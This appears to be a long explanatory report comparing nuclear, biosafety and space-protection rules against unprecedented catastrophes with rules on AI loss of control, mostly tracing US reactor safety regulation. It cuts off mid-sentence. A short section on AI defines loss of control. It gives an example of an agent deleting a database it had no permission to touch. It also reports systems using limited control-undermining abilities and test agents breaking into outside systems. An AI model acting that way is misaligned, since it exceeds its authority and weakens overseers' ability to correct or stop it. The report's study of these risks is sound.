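# Binding rules against catastrophes that had never happened: nuclear, biosafety and planetary protection law, and AI loss of control

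## What counts as a never-observed catastrophe and a binding rule

A never-observed catastrophe is a disaster of a kind that had not occurred when the rule against it took effect, even if smaller related failures had. American nuclear regulations, for example, cover the rupture of a reactor's largest pipe. Conditions on research grants have covered an epidemic from genetically altered bacteria and a pandemic from a laboratory-enhanced virus, and a treaty covers harm on Earth from extraterrestrial matter. Since 2025, rules in California and the European Union have addressed the loss of human control over AI systems.

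Safety law is usually based on records of past accidents. For fire codes, fire services and insurers count fires and deaths, and a committee can compare buildings with and without sprinklers to see whether sprinklers help. But the United States requires every water-cooled power reactor to be able to survive the sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in its cooling system, even though no commercial power reactor is known to have suffered one. *Reassessing Double-Ended Guillotine Break Requirements* (Weaver, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found no such break in more than 20,000 reactor-years of operation, across 647 reactors in 35 countries. Weaver and colleagues wrote for Idaho National Laboratory and want the regulator to drop the requirement, so they have a reason to stress the clean record, but an accident of that size would be very hard to hide.

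Somebody described each of the catastrophes in this report in advance, often in detail. Without a description, nobody could have written a rule against it. This distinguishes them from "black swans", which Nassim Taleb defines as extreme events that people fail to predict and find easy to explain afterwards. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) applies Taleb's term to AI.

### Three states of evidence

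"Never observed" covers three different situations. In the first, neither the feared catastrophe nor any precursor has happened. A precursor is a real event that shares part of the catastrophe's causal chain without its full harm. In the second, only precursors have happened. In the third, events of the same kind have happened on a smaller scale, and the fear is mostly of a larger one.

No catastrophe caused by extraterrestrial life, nor any precursor to one, had occurred when the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 obliged states to avoid adverse changes on Earth from extraterrestrial matter. Nobody had found extraterrestrial life, and nobody has confirmed any since. Mirror organisms, hypothetical cells built from mirror-image versions of life's ordinary molecules, belong in the same category because nobody has made one.

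When the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) settled its rule in the winter of 1973–74, the large pipe break had only precursors. Pipes had cracked and burst in conventional plants, and a few small reactors had damaged their fuel in other ways. An epidemic caused by recombinant DNA research, which moves genes between species, also had only precursors, and weaker ones. By 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) attached safety rules to its grants, laboratory workers had long been catching the natural microbes they studied, so escapes were familiar. But the idea that a bacterium carrying foreign genes might start an epidemic was conjecture. AI loss of control probably belongs with these two, for reasons given below.

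The escape of a virus that had been made more transmissible was closer to past experience. In 2003 and 2004 researchers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught the SARS virus in laboratories, and the Beijing infections spread to people outside. The escape of an enhanced virus would differ from those cases mainly in degree, so smaller events of the same kind were on record by 2014, when the US government paused new funding for some research on enhancing viruses. Most American rules on beyond-design-basis accidents, meaning reactor accidents more severe or less likely than those a plant's designers had to provide for, also followed a smaller event. They came after 1979, when part of the core melted at Three Mile Island but little radioactivity got out. Full-scale accidents later happened at Chernobyl and Fukushima, so rules made after that no longer address something never observed.

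Whether a catastrophe counts as never observed depends on how broadly its kind is defined. In 1986 an 18-inch feedwater pipe burst at the Surry plant in Virginia and killed four workers. Its wall had worn from half an inch to as little as a twentieth of an inch. The pipe lay outside the reactor's own coolant loop, so Weaver and colleagues still count zero breaks and treat Surry as a lesson about how pipes actually fail. A defender of the rule could just as fairly call it a smaller event of the same kind. Any disaster is unprecedented if its kind is defined narrowly enough, and people who want a rule removed have a reason to define it that way.

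### Questions that no trial can settle

In the 1970s, two nuclear industry insiders explained in the journal *Minerva* why evidence about such disasters remains scarce. One was Alvin Weinberg, a physicist and the longtime director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In *Science and trans-science*, Weinberg (1972) gave the name "trans-science" to questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer.

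In one of his examples, a dose of 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the mutation rate in mice. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies accepted for the public at the time, raises the rate by half a per cent. Detecting that increase directly, at 95 per cent confidence, would take about eight billion mice.

Another is the catastrophic reactor accident. Analysts estimated its probability by combining the failure rates of components along the branches of an "accident tree". Weinberg distrusted the results because nobody could prove that the tree included every way for the plant to fail, and because the probability was too small to check. He gives one in ten million per reactor per year as typical, and testing that directly would mean running something like 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

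Estimates from the period support his view. In the mid-1960s the AEC tried to add probabilities to its study of worst-case accidents. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that one contractor estimated a major accident would happen at most once in 500 years of operation, while a second method produced figures between one in a hundred million and one in ten thousand trillion. The AEC's regulatory staff concluded that the numbers were useless.

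Fifty more years of operation add only limited evidence. Twenty thousand reactor-years is a five-hundredth of the running time in Weinberg's imaginary test. With no breaks observed, dividing three by the number of reactor-years gives a rough 95 per cent upper limit of about 1.5 breaks per 10,000 reactor-years. This is above both cut-offs that Weaver and colleagues cite for treating an event as outside the design basis or as not credible, which are one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The clean record alone therefore can't support their conclusion. They also need evidence from metallurgy and models of how cracks grow, and they use both.

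A single accident can raise both scientific and trans-scientific questions, in Weinberg's terms. Science establishes that if every safety rod in a boiling water reactor failed when the turbine tripped, a catastrophe would follow unless the plant had further defences. Whether all the rods could fail together is trans-scientific, and qualified experts disagreed about it. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, also made a trans-scientific claim when it petitioned to change the rule and described the large pipe break as "widely viewed as an incredible event".

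A correspondent replied to Weinberg in *Minerva*, in a letter also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, that he had mixed questions science could never answer with questions it could not answer yet. If the ignorance is temporary, a rule should include a way to loosen or tighten it as results come in. If the ignorance is permanent, waiting for results is pointless, and any later change to the rule will rest on something else, such as cost or a change in what people will tolerate.

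Wolf Häfele, a German reactor designer, examines the reasons further in *Hypotheticality and the new challenges* (1974). He observes that engineers understand the laws of nature behind a component such as a control rod quite well, but never completely know the condition of a particular rod in a particular plant. They traditionally deal with this by trial and error, building a machine, watching how it fails, and then building a better one. With reactors, Häfele argues, nobody can accept the errors, because every country "is too small for that".

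Engineers can test a reactor's pressure vessel, rods and pumps separately, but then they have to assume how the parts will interact. Testing the whole plant removes that assumption but shows only that one plant worked at one time and place. Engineers can reduce the residual risk below any chosen level, but never to zero. Häfele called this region of remaining risk "hypotheticality". He thought that arguments within it must stay inconclusive, and that this partly explained why the public quarrel over reactors was so strange.

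Weinberg's and Häfele's ideas overlap but are not the same. Weinberg's reactor test is impossible because it would take too long, while Häfele's is unacceptable because a failed trial would itself be the disaster. Releasing Martian soil to see what happens would be unacceptable for Häfele's reason. Recombinant DNA was easier to test because biologists could try altered bacteria on animals inside a sealed laboratory.

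Weinberg wanted scientists to answer every question they could, say openly where their knowledge stopped, and leave the remaining questions to hearings with cross-examination. Häfele argued that the repeated rounds of a licensing hearing could replace trial and error. This seems the weakest step in his essay. Trial and error improves a machine because the machine breaks when the engineer is wrong, but the parties to a hearing can agree and still both be wrong about the plant. A hearing may still be a good way to decide who has to live with the risk.

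### Kinds of legal force

A binding rule is a duty backed by a legal sanction. Rules against never-observed catastrophes have taken several legal forms, which differ considerably in whom they apply to.

| Form | Whom it binds | What can follow a breach | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statute or regulation | Everyone in the jurisdiction who carries on the activity | Fines, court orders, sometimes prosecution | The US rule on emergency cooling of reactors |
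| Licence condition | The licence holder | Fines; suspension or loss of the licence | Terms of a reactor's operating licence |
| Funding condition | Whoever takes the money | Suspension or loss of the grant | NIH rules on recombinant DNA, 1976 |
| Treaty | States that have joined | Claims and protests by other states; seldom a court | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 |
| Voluntary guidance | Nobody, in law | Criticism, loss of standing | Planetary protection policy of COSPAR, an international committee of space scientists |

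The pipe-break rule is a regulation that requires a plant's owner to calculate how the emergency cooling system would perform after a range of postulated breaks. The owner must also show that the results meet fixed acceptance criteria, which are measurable limits on things such as the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel (Federal Register, 2025). In a notice on draft guidance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which succeeded the AEC as regulator, calls this approach "non-mechanistic", meaning that the analysis starts with the pipe already broken and nobody has to show how it could break. One way for a law to get around hypotheticality is to skip the question of probability, as this rule does.

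A licence gives the state a point of control, meaning an actor or a step through which the law can stop an activity before it starts. Grants do the same for research, but only for researchers who need the money. The NIH rules of 1976 covered most American universities that worked with recombinant DNA but did not bind companies that paid for their own experiments. A treaty binds governments, so it normally affects a private launch company only through a national law or a launch approval.

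Voluntary guidance, which lawyers often call "soft law", does not count as a binding rule, but it can become a duty if a regulator or funder adopts it or a contract includes it. The two can also overlap. For example, companies choose whether to sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but the underlying AI Act binds them either way.

### What loss of control means

The most widely used definition of AI loss of control comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by a panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It means that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The panel says this would require a system that is capable of undermining human control, has a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and is deployed in a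 way that gives it the opportunity.

The part about regaining control distinguishes loss of control from the much more common case of an agent exceeding its authority. If an AI agent deletes a database it had no permission to touch, and its operator notices, revokes its access and restores a backup, the damage may be expensive, but the operator is still in control. It would be loss of control if copies of the agent were running on machines that nobody could find or switch off. The panel distinguishes its scenarios from the unintended behaviour of present systems in the same way.

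Other definitions are broader. The European code, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and does not require the loss to be lasting. A bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 is much broader. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who compared definitions for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, quote a list from the bill in which merely operating beyond the intended scope counts as loss of control, which would include the deleted database.

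Stix and colleagues instead propose three degrees: "deviation" for harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control for great damage that is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control for outcomes as severe and permanent as human extinction. They worry that loose definitions will produce false alarms and discredit the subject. The Bengio panel's definition is better for comparing AI with reactors or viruses, since a rule against agents exceeding their authority would cover something that already happens.

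By that definition, the evidence in 2026 consists only of precursors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February) describes early signs of the relevant capabilities, at levels too low to enable loss of control. It also records wide disagreement among experts, some of whom find the scenarios implausible while others take extinction seriously. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August) reports that systems use limited control-undermining abilities in certain scenarios, and classes this as evidence about component capabilities. The incidents that summer, in which AI agents under test broke into outside organisations' systems, are evidence of the same kind. Researchers can test the parts but cannot responsibly test the whole, which is close to Häfele's position with reactors.

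### Five questions for every case

Comparing these rules fairly means asking the same things of each, as of the date when it took effect.

- What did people fear? The answer should name an event, and say how broadly its "kind" extends.
- What did they know? This covers the state of the evidence, and whether the gaps were ones that research could fill.
- Whom did the rule bind? Whoever stood outside the point of control belongs in the answer as well.
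- What did it require? A measurable acceptance criterion is a different sort of duty from an instruction to take care.
- What could relax it? New evidence is one possibility. Others are an exemption, a change of regulator, or the end of the activity itself.

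## Reactor design-basis accidents, 1950 to 1974

When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, no commercial reactor had yet run, so none had failed. That year's Atomic Energy Act required the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. According to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), the agency did not know, among other things, how radiation would change the metals in a reactor, how long steel would last under stress there, or how best to limit people's exposure after a large accident.

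The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed each plant separately, in two stages. A company could get a construction permit by giving "reasonable assurance" that its plant would be safe, but it had to settle the open questions before loading fuel. Licensing applied to privately owned reactors but not to the AEC's own, such as those that made plutonium for weapons. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed each application. Its chairman told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

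The main hazard was heat that operators cannot switch off. Control rods can stop the splitting of uranium within seconds, but the radioactive products of earlier splitting keep decaying. Just after shutdown, this decay produces about 7 per cent of the reactor's full-power heat, or about 210 megawatts in a plant of 3,000 thermal megawatts, which yields roughly 1,000 megawatts of electricity. If the cooling water escapes through a broken pipe and nothing replaces it, this heat can melt the core and release the radioactive material in the fuel.

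### The maximum credible accident

AEC officials had no failure statistics for calculating the probability of such a melt, so they made each applicant plan for the worst accident that experts found believable, which the agency called the "maximum credible accident". For water-cooled reactors, this was usually the break of a large coolant pipe. The applicant had to calculate the consequences using pessimistic assumptions about what followed the accident, and show that they stayed within limits. Engineers call this method deterministic because the calculation contains no probabilities. Someone still had to judge which accidents were likely enough to count, but could do so without estimating their probabilities numerically.

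In 1962 the AEC added dose limits to the method in its siting regulation, 10 CFR Part 100. An applicant had to assume that a large part of the core's radioactive contents had escaped into the containment building, which then leaked at the slow rate its designers expected. A companion AEC paper suggested assuming the escape of all the noble gases, half the iodine and 1 per cent of the solids, a release that would require substantial melting of the core. The owner had to control an exclusion area around the plant, large enough that a person at its edge for the first two hours would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid. The same limits applied at the outer edge of a surrounding zone with few residents, for as long as the radioactive cloud took to pass. The nearest sizeable town had to be at least a third farther from the reactor than that outer edge.

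Twenty-five rem is fifty times the annual limit of 0.5 rem that radiation committees then recommended for members of the public. The AEC presented its figures as reference values for comparing sites and did not claim that such doses were acceptable. Applicants had to assume that much of the core had melted, but they could also assume that the containment held, and the rule depended heavily on this second assumption.

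Two design principles supported the method. Defence in depth means using several barriers and safety systems so that the public does not depend on any one of them. The ceramic fuel pellets retain much of the radioactive material, and the metal cladding, the steel vessel and pipes, and the containment surround them. Distance from towns gave further protection. Under the single-failure criterion, the designer assumes that one safety component fails in addition to the accident itself, and the remaining equipment must still do its job. Even if one pump can supply enough water, the plant needs a second pump with a separate power supply.

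*The Technology of Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a 1964 handbook edited by T. J. Thompson and J. G. Beckerley, acknowledged that experts disagreed about how many independent failures could credibly occur in one accident. Some drew the line at two, and others drew it higher. But its review of past reactor accidents found that most had at least three causes, namely a design flaw, a human error and a problem with instruments. For example, at SL-1, a small army reactor in Idaho where an accident killed three men in 1961, crews had to lift control rods by hand to attach them, and lifting one rod far enough could start a chain reaction. The operators almost certainly pulled the central rod much too far, and only one floor monitor was working. Elizabeth Hogan, a critic of nuclear power, sent the handbook passage to Congress, and Conway (1967), executive director of its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy,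 forwarded her letter to the AEC.

Hogan had also found an awkward argument in the AEC's safety evaluation for Indian Point 2, a plant north of New York City. The staff wrote that nobody could analyse whether a fire in the control wiring might cause a power surge, because fire damage is random and the possible faults are almost endless. They declared the relevant criterion satisfied because a literature search had found no record of a fire damaging a reactor in this way. A short record without such an accident is weak evidence, and the staff used it in place of an analysis they had called impossible. In 1975 a cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama caused no power surge, but it disabled the emergency cooling systems of one reactor.

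A reactor's pressure vessel is the thick steel container around the core. If it split open, emergency cooling water could run straight out, and fragments might pierce the containment. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) reports that reactor experts in the early 1960s thought such a rupture beyond belief, so they designed nothing to cope with it. In 1965 the advisory committee urged the industry to inspect vessels better and to design plants that could survive a rupture. The AEC's staff acted on the advice about inspection but largely ignored the advice about design. Manufacturers were indignant. One industry representative wondered whether the committee was just thinking up things to protect against, and if so, "where is it going to stop?"

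The question was fair, because anyone can imagine a worse accident than the last one on the list, and without probabilities the AEC had no principled way to decide where the list should end. It chose a break in the largest coolant pipe as the worst accident a reactor had to be designed to withstand.

### WASH-740 and its unpublished sequel

The need to insure reactors forced the AEC to consider accidents worse than the credible ones. In the mid-1950s private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, far more than they had offered for any other hazard, but a severe accident might cost much more than that. General Electric told Congress in 1957 that without a government scheme it would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois. The Joint Committee wanted estimates of the probability and damage of a major accident, and the AEC asked Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York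 to produce them.

Brookhaven delivered the resulting study, WASH-740, in March 1957. In its worst case, a reactor of 500 thermal megawatts lost its coolant, both its emergency cooling and its containment failed, and conditions outside were highly unfavourable. The Brookhaven scientists estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. They had no data on the likelihood of such an accident, so they relied on expert opinion. Walker reports estimates from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year, while Wellock puts the figure at around one in a million. The AEC conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure, a kind of question that Weinberg named 15 years later.

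Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act later that year. The government added $500 million to the private insurance, a figure that a congressional aide had suggested rather arbitrarily, and the Act capped compensation at the total of $560 million. Victims of a larger accident would have to ask Congress for more. The cap was 8 per cent of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case, so the potential victims of a catastrophe still bore most of the financial risk.

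The Act covered only reactors licensed within ten years, and the Joint Committee wanted a new study before extending it. Brookhaven began work in 1964. Some AEC officials hoped that better safety equipment would lower the estimates of accident damage, but the planned reactors were far larger. Brookhaven modeled a plant producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity, and assumed that its core melted and its containment had a large hole. Contamination could cover an area the size of Pennsylvania. One early estimate reached 45,000 deaths, and the damage estimate rose to $17 billion. The Brookhaven team declined to estimate the probability of such an accident.

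The AEC therefore hired Planning Research Corporation, the contractor that produced the limit of one major accident in 500 years of reactor operation. That limit probably reflects little more than the short operating record. The firm had data from about 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe, and three divided by 1,500 is one in 500. Its analysts believed the true chance was smaller but could not say how much smaller.

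For a fleet of 1,000 reactors, one accident in 500 reactor-years means two major accidents every year. The second estimate, between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year, means between one accident in 100,000 years and one in ten trillion years for the same fleet. The highest estimate is 20 trillion times the lowest. No rule could be based on these figures, because two accidents a year would have ended the industry, and the other rates would have made most safety equipment pointless.

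Officials also faced a political dilemma, which Walker describes in detail. If they published the damage estimates, opponents of nuclear power would use them. But if they assumed that the containment worked, the estimates would be so low that Price-Anderson would seem unnecessary. Clifford Beck, who led the work at the AEC, proposed publishing a short summary without numbers and releasing the details months later. Industry representatives wanted to disclose even less. In June 1965 the AEC sent Congress a two-page letter saying that a major accident was very unlikely but that the damage could be "substantially more" than WASH-740 had estimated. It did not publish the study, and one commissioner persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to report on it.

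Another commissioner, John Palfrey, had argued for publication. He pointed out that the AEC was considering reactors near cities while asking Congress to keep insuring them. In effect, it was telling large populations to accept a risk that manufacturers would not accept. Walker's account does not suggest that his colleagues had a good answer.

### The China syndrome

In 1966 the advisory committee reviewed two large plants, Dresden 3 and Indian Point 2, and considered what would happen if the emergency cooling failed and the core melted. Its members trusted the containment of a small reactor to hold, but manufacturers had enlarged their reactors without enlarging the containments to match. In a large reactor, molten fuel might burn through the steel vessel and the concrete floor into the ground. This problem became known as the "China syndrome", after a joke that the fuel would keep going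 to China. The fuel might also react with water and cause a steam explosion that broke the building open.

Neither manufacturer could promise to stop a melted core. Westinghouse offered to put a water-cooled "core catcher" under the vessel at Indian Point but did not rely on it, and General Electric added another emergency cooling system at Dresden. The committee approved both plants. It also drafted a letter calling for rapid work on designs that could survive a melt even without emergency cooling. The commissioners feared the letter's effect on the public and asked the committee to hold it back while a task force studied the problem. The committee agreed, though some members protested.

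William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge, led the task force, and half of its twelve members came from industry. Its report of October 1967 was the first official public admission that the containment might fail after a loss of coolant, either within hours or after a few days. The task force nevertheless recommended relying on emergency cooling, with only a small effort on designs that could survive a meltdown. The AEC published the report with a press release that gave no hint of its contents.

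The same shift appears in the General Design Criteria, the AEC's basic requirements for every plant. According to Wellock, the 1965 draft had about two dozen criteria, one of which required the containment to hold even if the emergency cooling failed completely. By 1967 there were 70 criteria, and the containment needed only a "substantial margin" for such a failure. In exchange, the AEC extended the single-failure criterion from the control rods and shutdown systems to the electric power supply and the systems that cool the core and containment. The AEC adopted a final version of the criteria in 1971.

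The AEC weakened a draft requirement that its newest plants might not have met. It refused a larger concession to General Electric, which wanted looser containment rules in return for more reliable cooling. Beck replied that the company had missed the value of independent defences that work in different ways. But General Electric argued correctly that the AEC's choice of design-basis accidents left out small mishaps that could grow into serious ones, which is roughly what happened at Three Mile Island.

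Weinberg thought the episode had changed the basis of reactor safety. Before 1966, nuclear engineers could say that even the worst accident would do no harm outside the plant, because the containment would hold. Afterwards they had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very improbable. Their case depended on pumps and valves delivering water in time, and nobody had tested these together in a reactor that was losing its coolant.

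### An unexpected result in Idaho

The AEC already planned to run such a test in the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor (LOFT), a 50-megawatt reactor in Idaho that engineers would deliberately deprive of coolant. Officials had hoped to have it ready by 1965. In 1967 they changed its purpose from watching a core melt to testing emergency cooling, which meant redesigning it. Weak management by the contractor, strict quality standards and tight budgets delayed it further. The AEC continued to license plants during these delays.

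Engineers preparing for LOFT ran smaller experiments called Semiscale, in which electric heaters replaced nuclear fuel. In November and December 1970, they let water escape through a break in the model and then injected emergency coolant. High-pressure steam blocked the coolant's path, and about 90 per cent of it left through the break without reaching the core.

Semiscale was a poor copy of a power plant. Its core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real one. It also had a single coolant loop, where real plants have two to four, so the water had fewer ways to get past the steam. The failure showed that the AEC's methods for predicting how real systems would perform could miss something important, though not that those systems would fail. Those predictions were the main evidence that the systems would work.

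Tests at Oak Ridge raised a second worry, that the fuel cladding could shatter. Hot zirconium, the metal used for cladding, reacts with steam. The reaction produces hydrogen and more heat, and leaves the metal brittle. If the cladding shatters, the core can collapse into a heap that water cannot cool. Manufacturers said that cladding would survive up to 2,700 °F. The Oak Ridge researchers found that the damage depended on time at temperature as well as the peak, with cladding significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 °F or 35 minutes at 1,950 °F.

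The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, but in May 1971 the *Washington Post* reported the Semiscale failure on its front page. In June the agency issued interim criteria, effective immediately. Calculated cladding temperature could not exceed 2,300 °F, and no more than 1 per cent of the cladding could react with steam or water. Owners also had to assume that all the water injected while the reactor was emptying, about a quarter to a third of the supply, would be lost. To comply, some plants had to reduce power, by an estimated 7 or 8 per cent at Turkey Point in Florida.

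Walker concludes that mainly political reasons led the AEC to act before its own task force had finished. If so, it misjudged the effect. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which was then fighting a licence in Massachusetts, called the limits too loose and the computer models inadequate. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, privately told the AEC that his staff had doubts too. In December 1971 the board considering a licence for Indian Point 2 announced that it did not have enough information to grant one.

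### The hearings and the cooling rule

The AEC opened hearings on the criteria in January 1972, and they continued into 1973. Manufacturers defended their models, while opponents cross-examined government experts in public. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar of the AEC's regulatory staff testified that the models could not yet support licensing decisions. Opponents accused the agency of stifling a dissenting staff witness. The hearings were close to the adversarial kind that Weinberg wanted for questions science could not answer, and they revealed disagreements that the AEC had kept internal.

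The commissioners adopted the final rule, 10 CFR 50.46, in the winter of 1973–74. It requires a reactor's owner to analyse coolant pipe breaks up to a complete break of the largest pipe, with water pouring from both ends. The owner must assume that the reactor starts slightly above its licensed power and that the worst single failure disables part of the emergency cooling.

An appendix to the rule fixed many of the other assumptions. Owners had to add 20 per cent to the standard estimate of decay heat, and they had to calculate the reaction between zirconium and steam with an equation from 1962. As in the interim criteria, they could take no credit for emergency water injected while the reactor was emptying. They then compared the results with five acceptance criteria, which a notice in the Federal Register (2021) summarises and the eCFR, the government's online text of its regulations, gives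 in full:

- **Temperature.** The hottest cladding may not exceed 2,200 °F, or about 1,200 °C.
- **Oxidation.** At no point may more than 17 per cent of the cladding's original thickness oxidise. For a wall 0.6 millimetres thick, that is a tenth of a millimetre.
- **Hydrogen.** The amount may not exceed 1 per cent of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
- **Shape.** The core must keep a form that water can still cool.
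- **Long-term cooling.** The system must keep removing decay heat for as long as the fuel needs it.

The temperature limit was 100 °F lower than in the interim criteria, because further Oak Ridge tests had found that cladding became brittle with less oxidation above about 2,200 °F. No large pipe had ever broken, and nobody knew how often the largest one would, so the AEC wrote the break into the rule as an assumption. The remaining questions could be answered in laboratories. Researchers could, for example, heat a piece of cladding in steam and then squeeze it to see whether it cracked, and the AEC drew its limits from such experiments.

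This division made the rule enforceable. An owner who calculates 2,201 °F has failed, and an inspector doesn't have to judge whether the accident could happen. The margins can be narrow; the owner of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, for example, calculated a peak of 2,110 °F for its worst break.

But the rule sets limits on a calculation, and the calculation may be wrong. LOFT ran its first loss-of-coolant test with its nuclear core running in December 1978, almost five years after the rule and more than a decade late. The cladding's peak temperature was more than 1,000 °F below the limit, partly because water cooled the fuel earlier than the models had predicted. Idaho engineers also rebuilt Semiscale with a longer core and a second loop, and in later tests emergency water did reach the core. These tests support the AEC's claim that its assumptions were pessimistic, but they aren't conclusive,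 because LOFT's fuel rods were only about half as long as those in a power plant. In 1988 the NRC let owners use more realistic models if they also calculated the uncertainty.

Research on the cladding has been less reassuring. In its 2014 proposal *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, the NRC reported newly identified ways for fuel cladding to become brittle in such an accident. A later petition, described in the Federal Register, asked the commission to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with a different measure. When a limit is measurable, researchers can find out whether it is too strict or too lenient.

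### Judgment inside a promotional agency

Critics objected to the AEC deciding which accidents were credible, because it also wanted nuclear power to succeed. Its officials feared strict rules as well as accidents. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby warned that the technology might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". *Controlling the Atom*, by Mazuzan and Walker, treats the effort to protect the public without holding back the industry as a persistent theme of the agency's early years.

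The Fermi reactor in Michigan is the critics' best early case. In 1956 the advisory committee told the AEC that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at its site without danger to the public. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking. The commissioners then granted the permit by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional". Ten years later two pieces of zirconium broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. Designers had added the pieces to limit the damage from a loss of coolant, so the accident shows that a safety feature can cause the kind of accident it is meant to control. No serious release followed, and the reactor's design was so unusual that the accident is weak evidence about water-cooled plants.

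The AEC's defence was partly convincing. The agency never promised absolute safety, and its officials knew that one bad accident could destroy the industry they were promoting. It made permits provisional because it expected research to settle the open questions before plants ran. Manufacturers did not feel favoured and complained that the rules dealt with an imaginary world. Theodore Rockwell, an industry spokesman, said of the sudden double-ended pipe break that "things don't break that way".

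That defence works better for the cooling rule than for the agency's other conduct. The AEC's spending on safety research for water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year from 1968 to 1971, as orders for new plants grew and the agency gave priority to a more advanced reactor. It also withheld the WASH-740 update and tried to contain the Semiscale results. When a rule rests on expert judgment, outsiders need to know what the experts know, and here they often did not. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The NRC took over licensing in January 1975, and a separate agency took over promoting reactors.

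## Accidents beyond the reactor design basis, 1969 to 2026

The AEC's analyses of design-basis accidents assumed that the control rods would go in and stop the chain reaction. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, challenged this assumption in 1969. Routine disturbances, such as a loss of feedwater, happened about once a year at a typical plant and could require a rapid shutdown. If the rods stayed out, the reactor would keep producing heat it could not shed, and the rising pressure could break the cooling system open. Engineers call a disturbance of this kind without the emergency shutdown, or scram, an "anticipated transient without scram" (ATWS).

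According to Wellock, the first accident beyond the design basis to get regulators' attention was the anticipated transient without scram (ATWS), in which a reactor fails to shut down automatically after a disturbance. Epler estimated that a shutdown system would fail about once in a thousand demands. At that rate, if the United States had 1,000 reactors and each had one disturbance a year, it could expect an ATWS every year. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff also used one in a thousand. General Electric calculated the probability of failure as 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about one in 400 trillion. All four American reactor manufacturers said that an ATWS was not credible. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the commission, called General Electric's figure "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities".

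Most of a gap that size can come from assuming that failures are independent. Suppose a reactor has five relays, any one of which can shut it down, and each fails once in a thousand demands. If the failures are independent, all five fail together with probability (10⁻³)⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵, which is close to General Electric's answer. If there is also a chance *c* that one defect disables all five at once, the probability of system failure becomes roughly 10⁻¹⁵ + *c*. When *c* is one in 10,000, the first term is negligible, and adding a sixth or seventh relay of the same make would reduce the risk by almost nothing.

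Engineers call these shared breakdowns common-cause failures. Epler was thinking of events such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect, and a manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the probability of an ATWS between one in 100 and one in 10,000. The range is wide because a laboratory can measure how often one relay fails but can't test for a defect that nobody has thought of.

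The argument led the AEC's staff to name a numerical target for the first time, though only informally. Under it, a major accident should happen no more than once in a million reactor-years, and any single route to one, such as an ATWS, no more than once in ten million. The second figure matches the one in Weinberg's imaginary test, so experience could not confirm it. The staff and the manufacturers went on arguing for 15 years.

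### The exclusion of Class 9 accidents

The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed in January 1970, required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of their decisions. For reactors, the AEC sorted possible accidents into nine classes. Class 9 covered sequences of failures more severe than those in the design basis, and the AEC left major Class 9 accidents out of its environmental statements. It judged their probability to be about one in 100 million and did not consider them credible.

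The Environmental Protection Agency wanted more than the AEC's judgment that Class 9 accidents were incredible. In 1971 a federal court had also ordered the AEC to consider a broader range of hazards, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. In March 1973 officials from the President's Council on Environmental Quality met the AEC about its claim and said that "they should tell the world why they think so". The AEC responded by stating in its environmental statements that a forthcoming study would deal with the probabilities, and it kept licensing plants in the meantime. The NRC dropped the exclusion of Class 9 accidents in 1980, after Three Mile Island.

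### The Reactor Safety Study

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led that study, often called WASH-1400 after its report number. The AEC's leaders hoped it would counter WASH-740, the Brookhaven study of worst-case damage, by showing how improbable such damage was. Hanauer, who recruited Rasmussen, wrote, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" In May 1973, when he had done little of the analysis, Rasmussen won over the last doubtful commissioner with a rough estimate that the chance of a core melt with serious health effects was one in a million.

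About 60 people worked on the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which cost some four million dollars. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor, meaning an estimate of accident frequency and harm that combines the failure rates of parts along many possible sequences. Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram:

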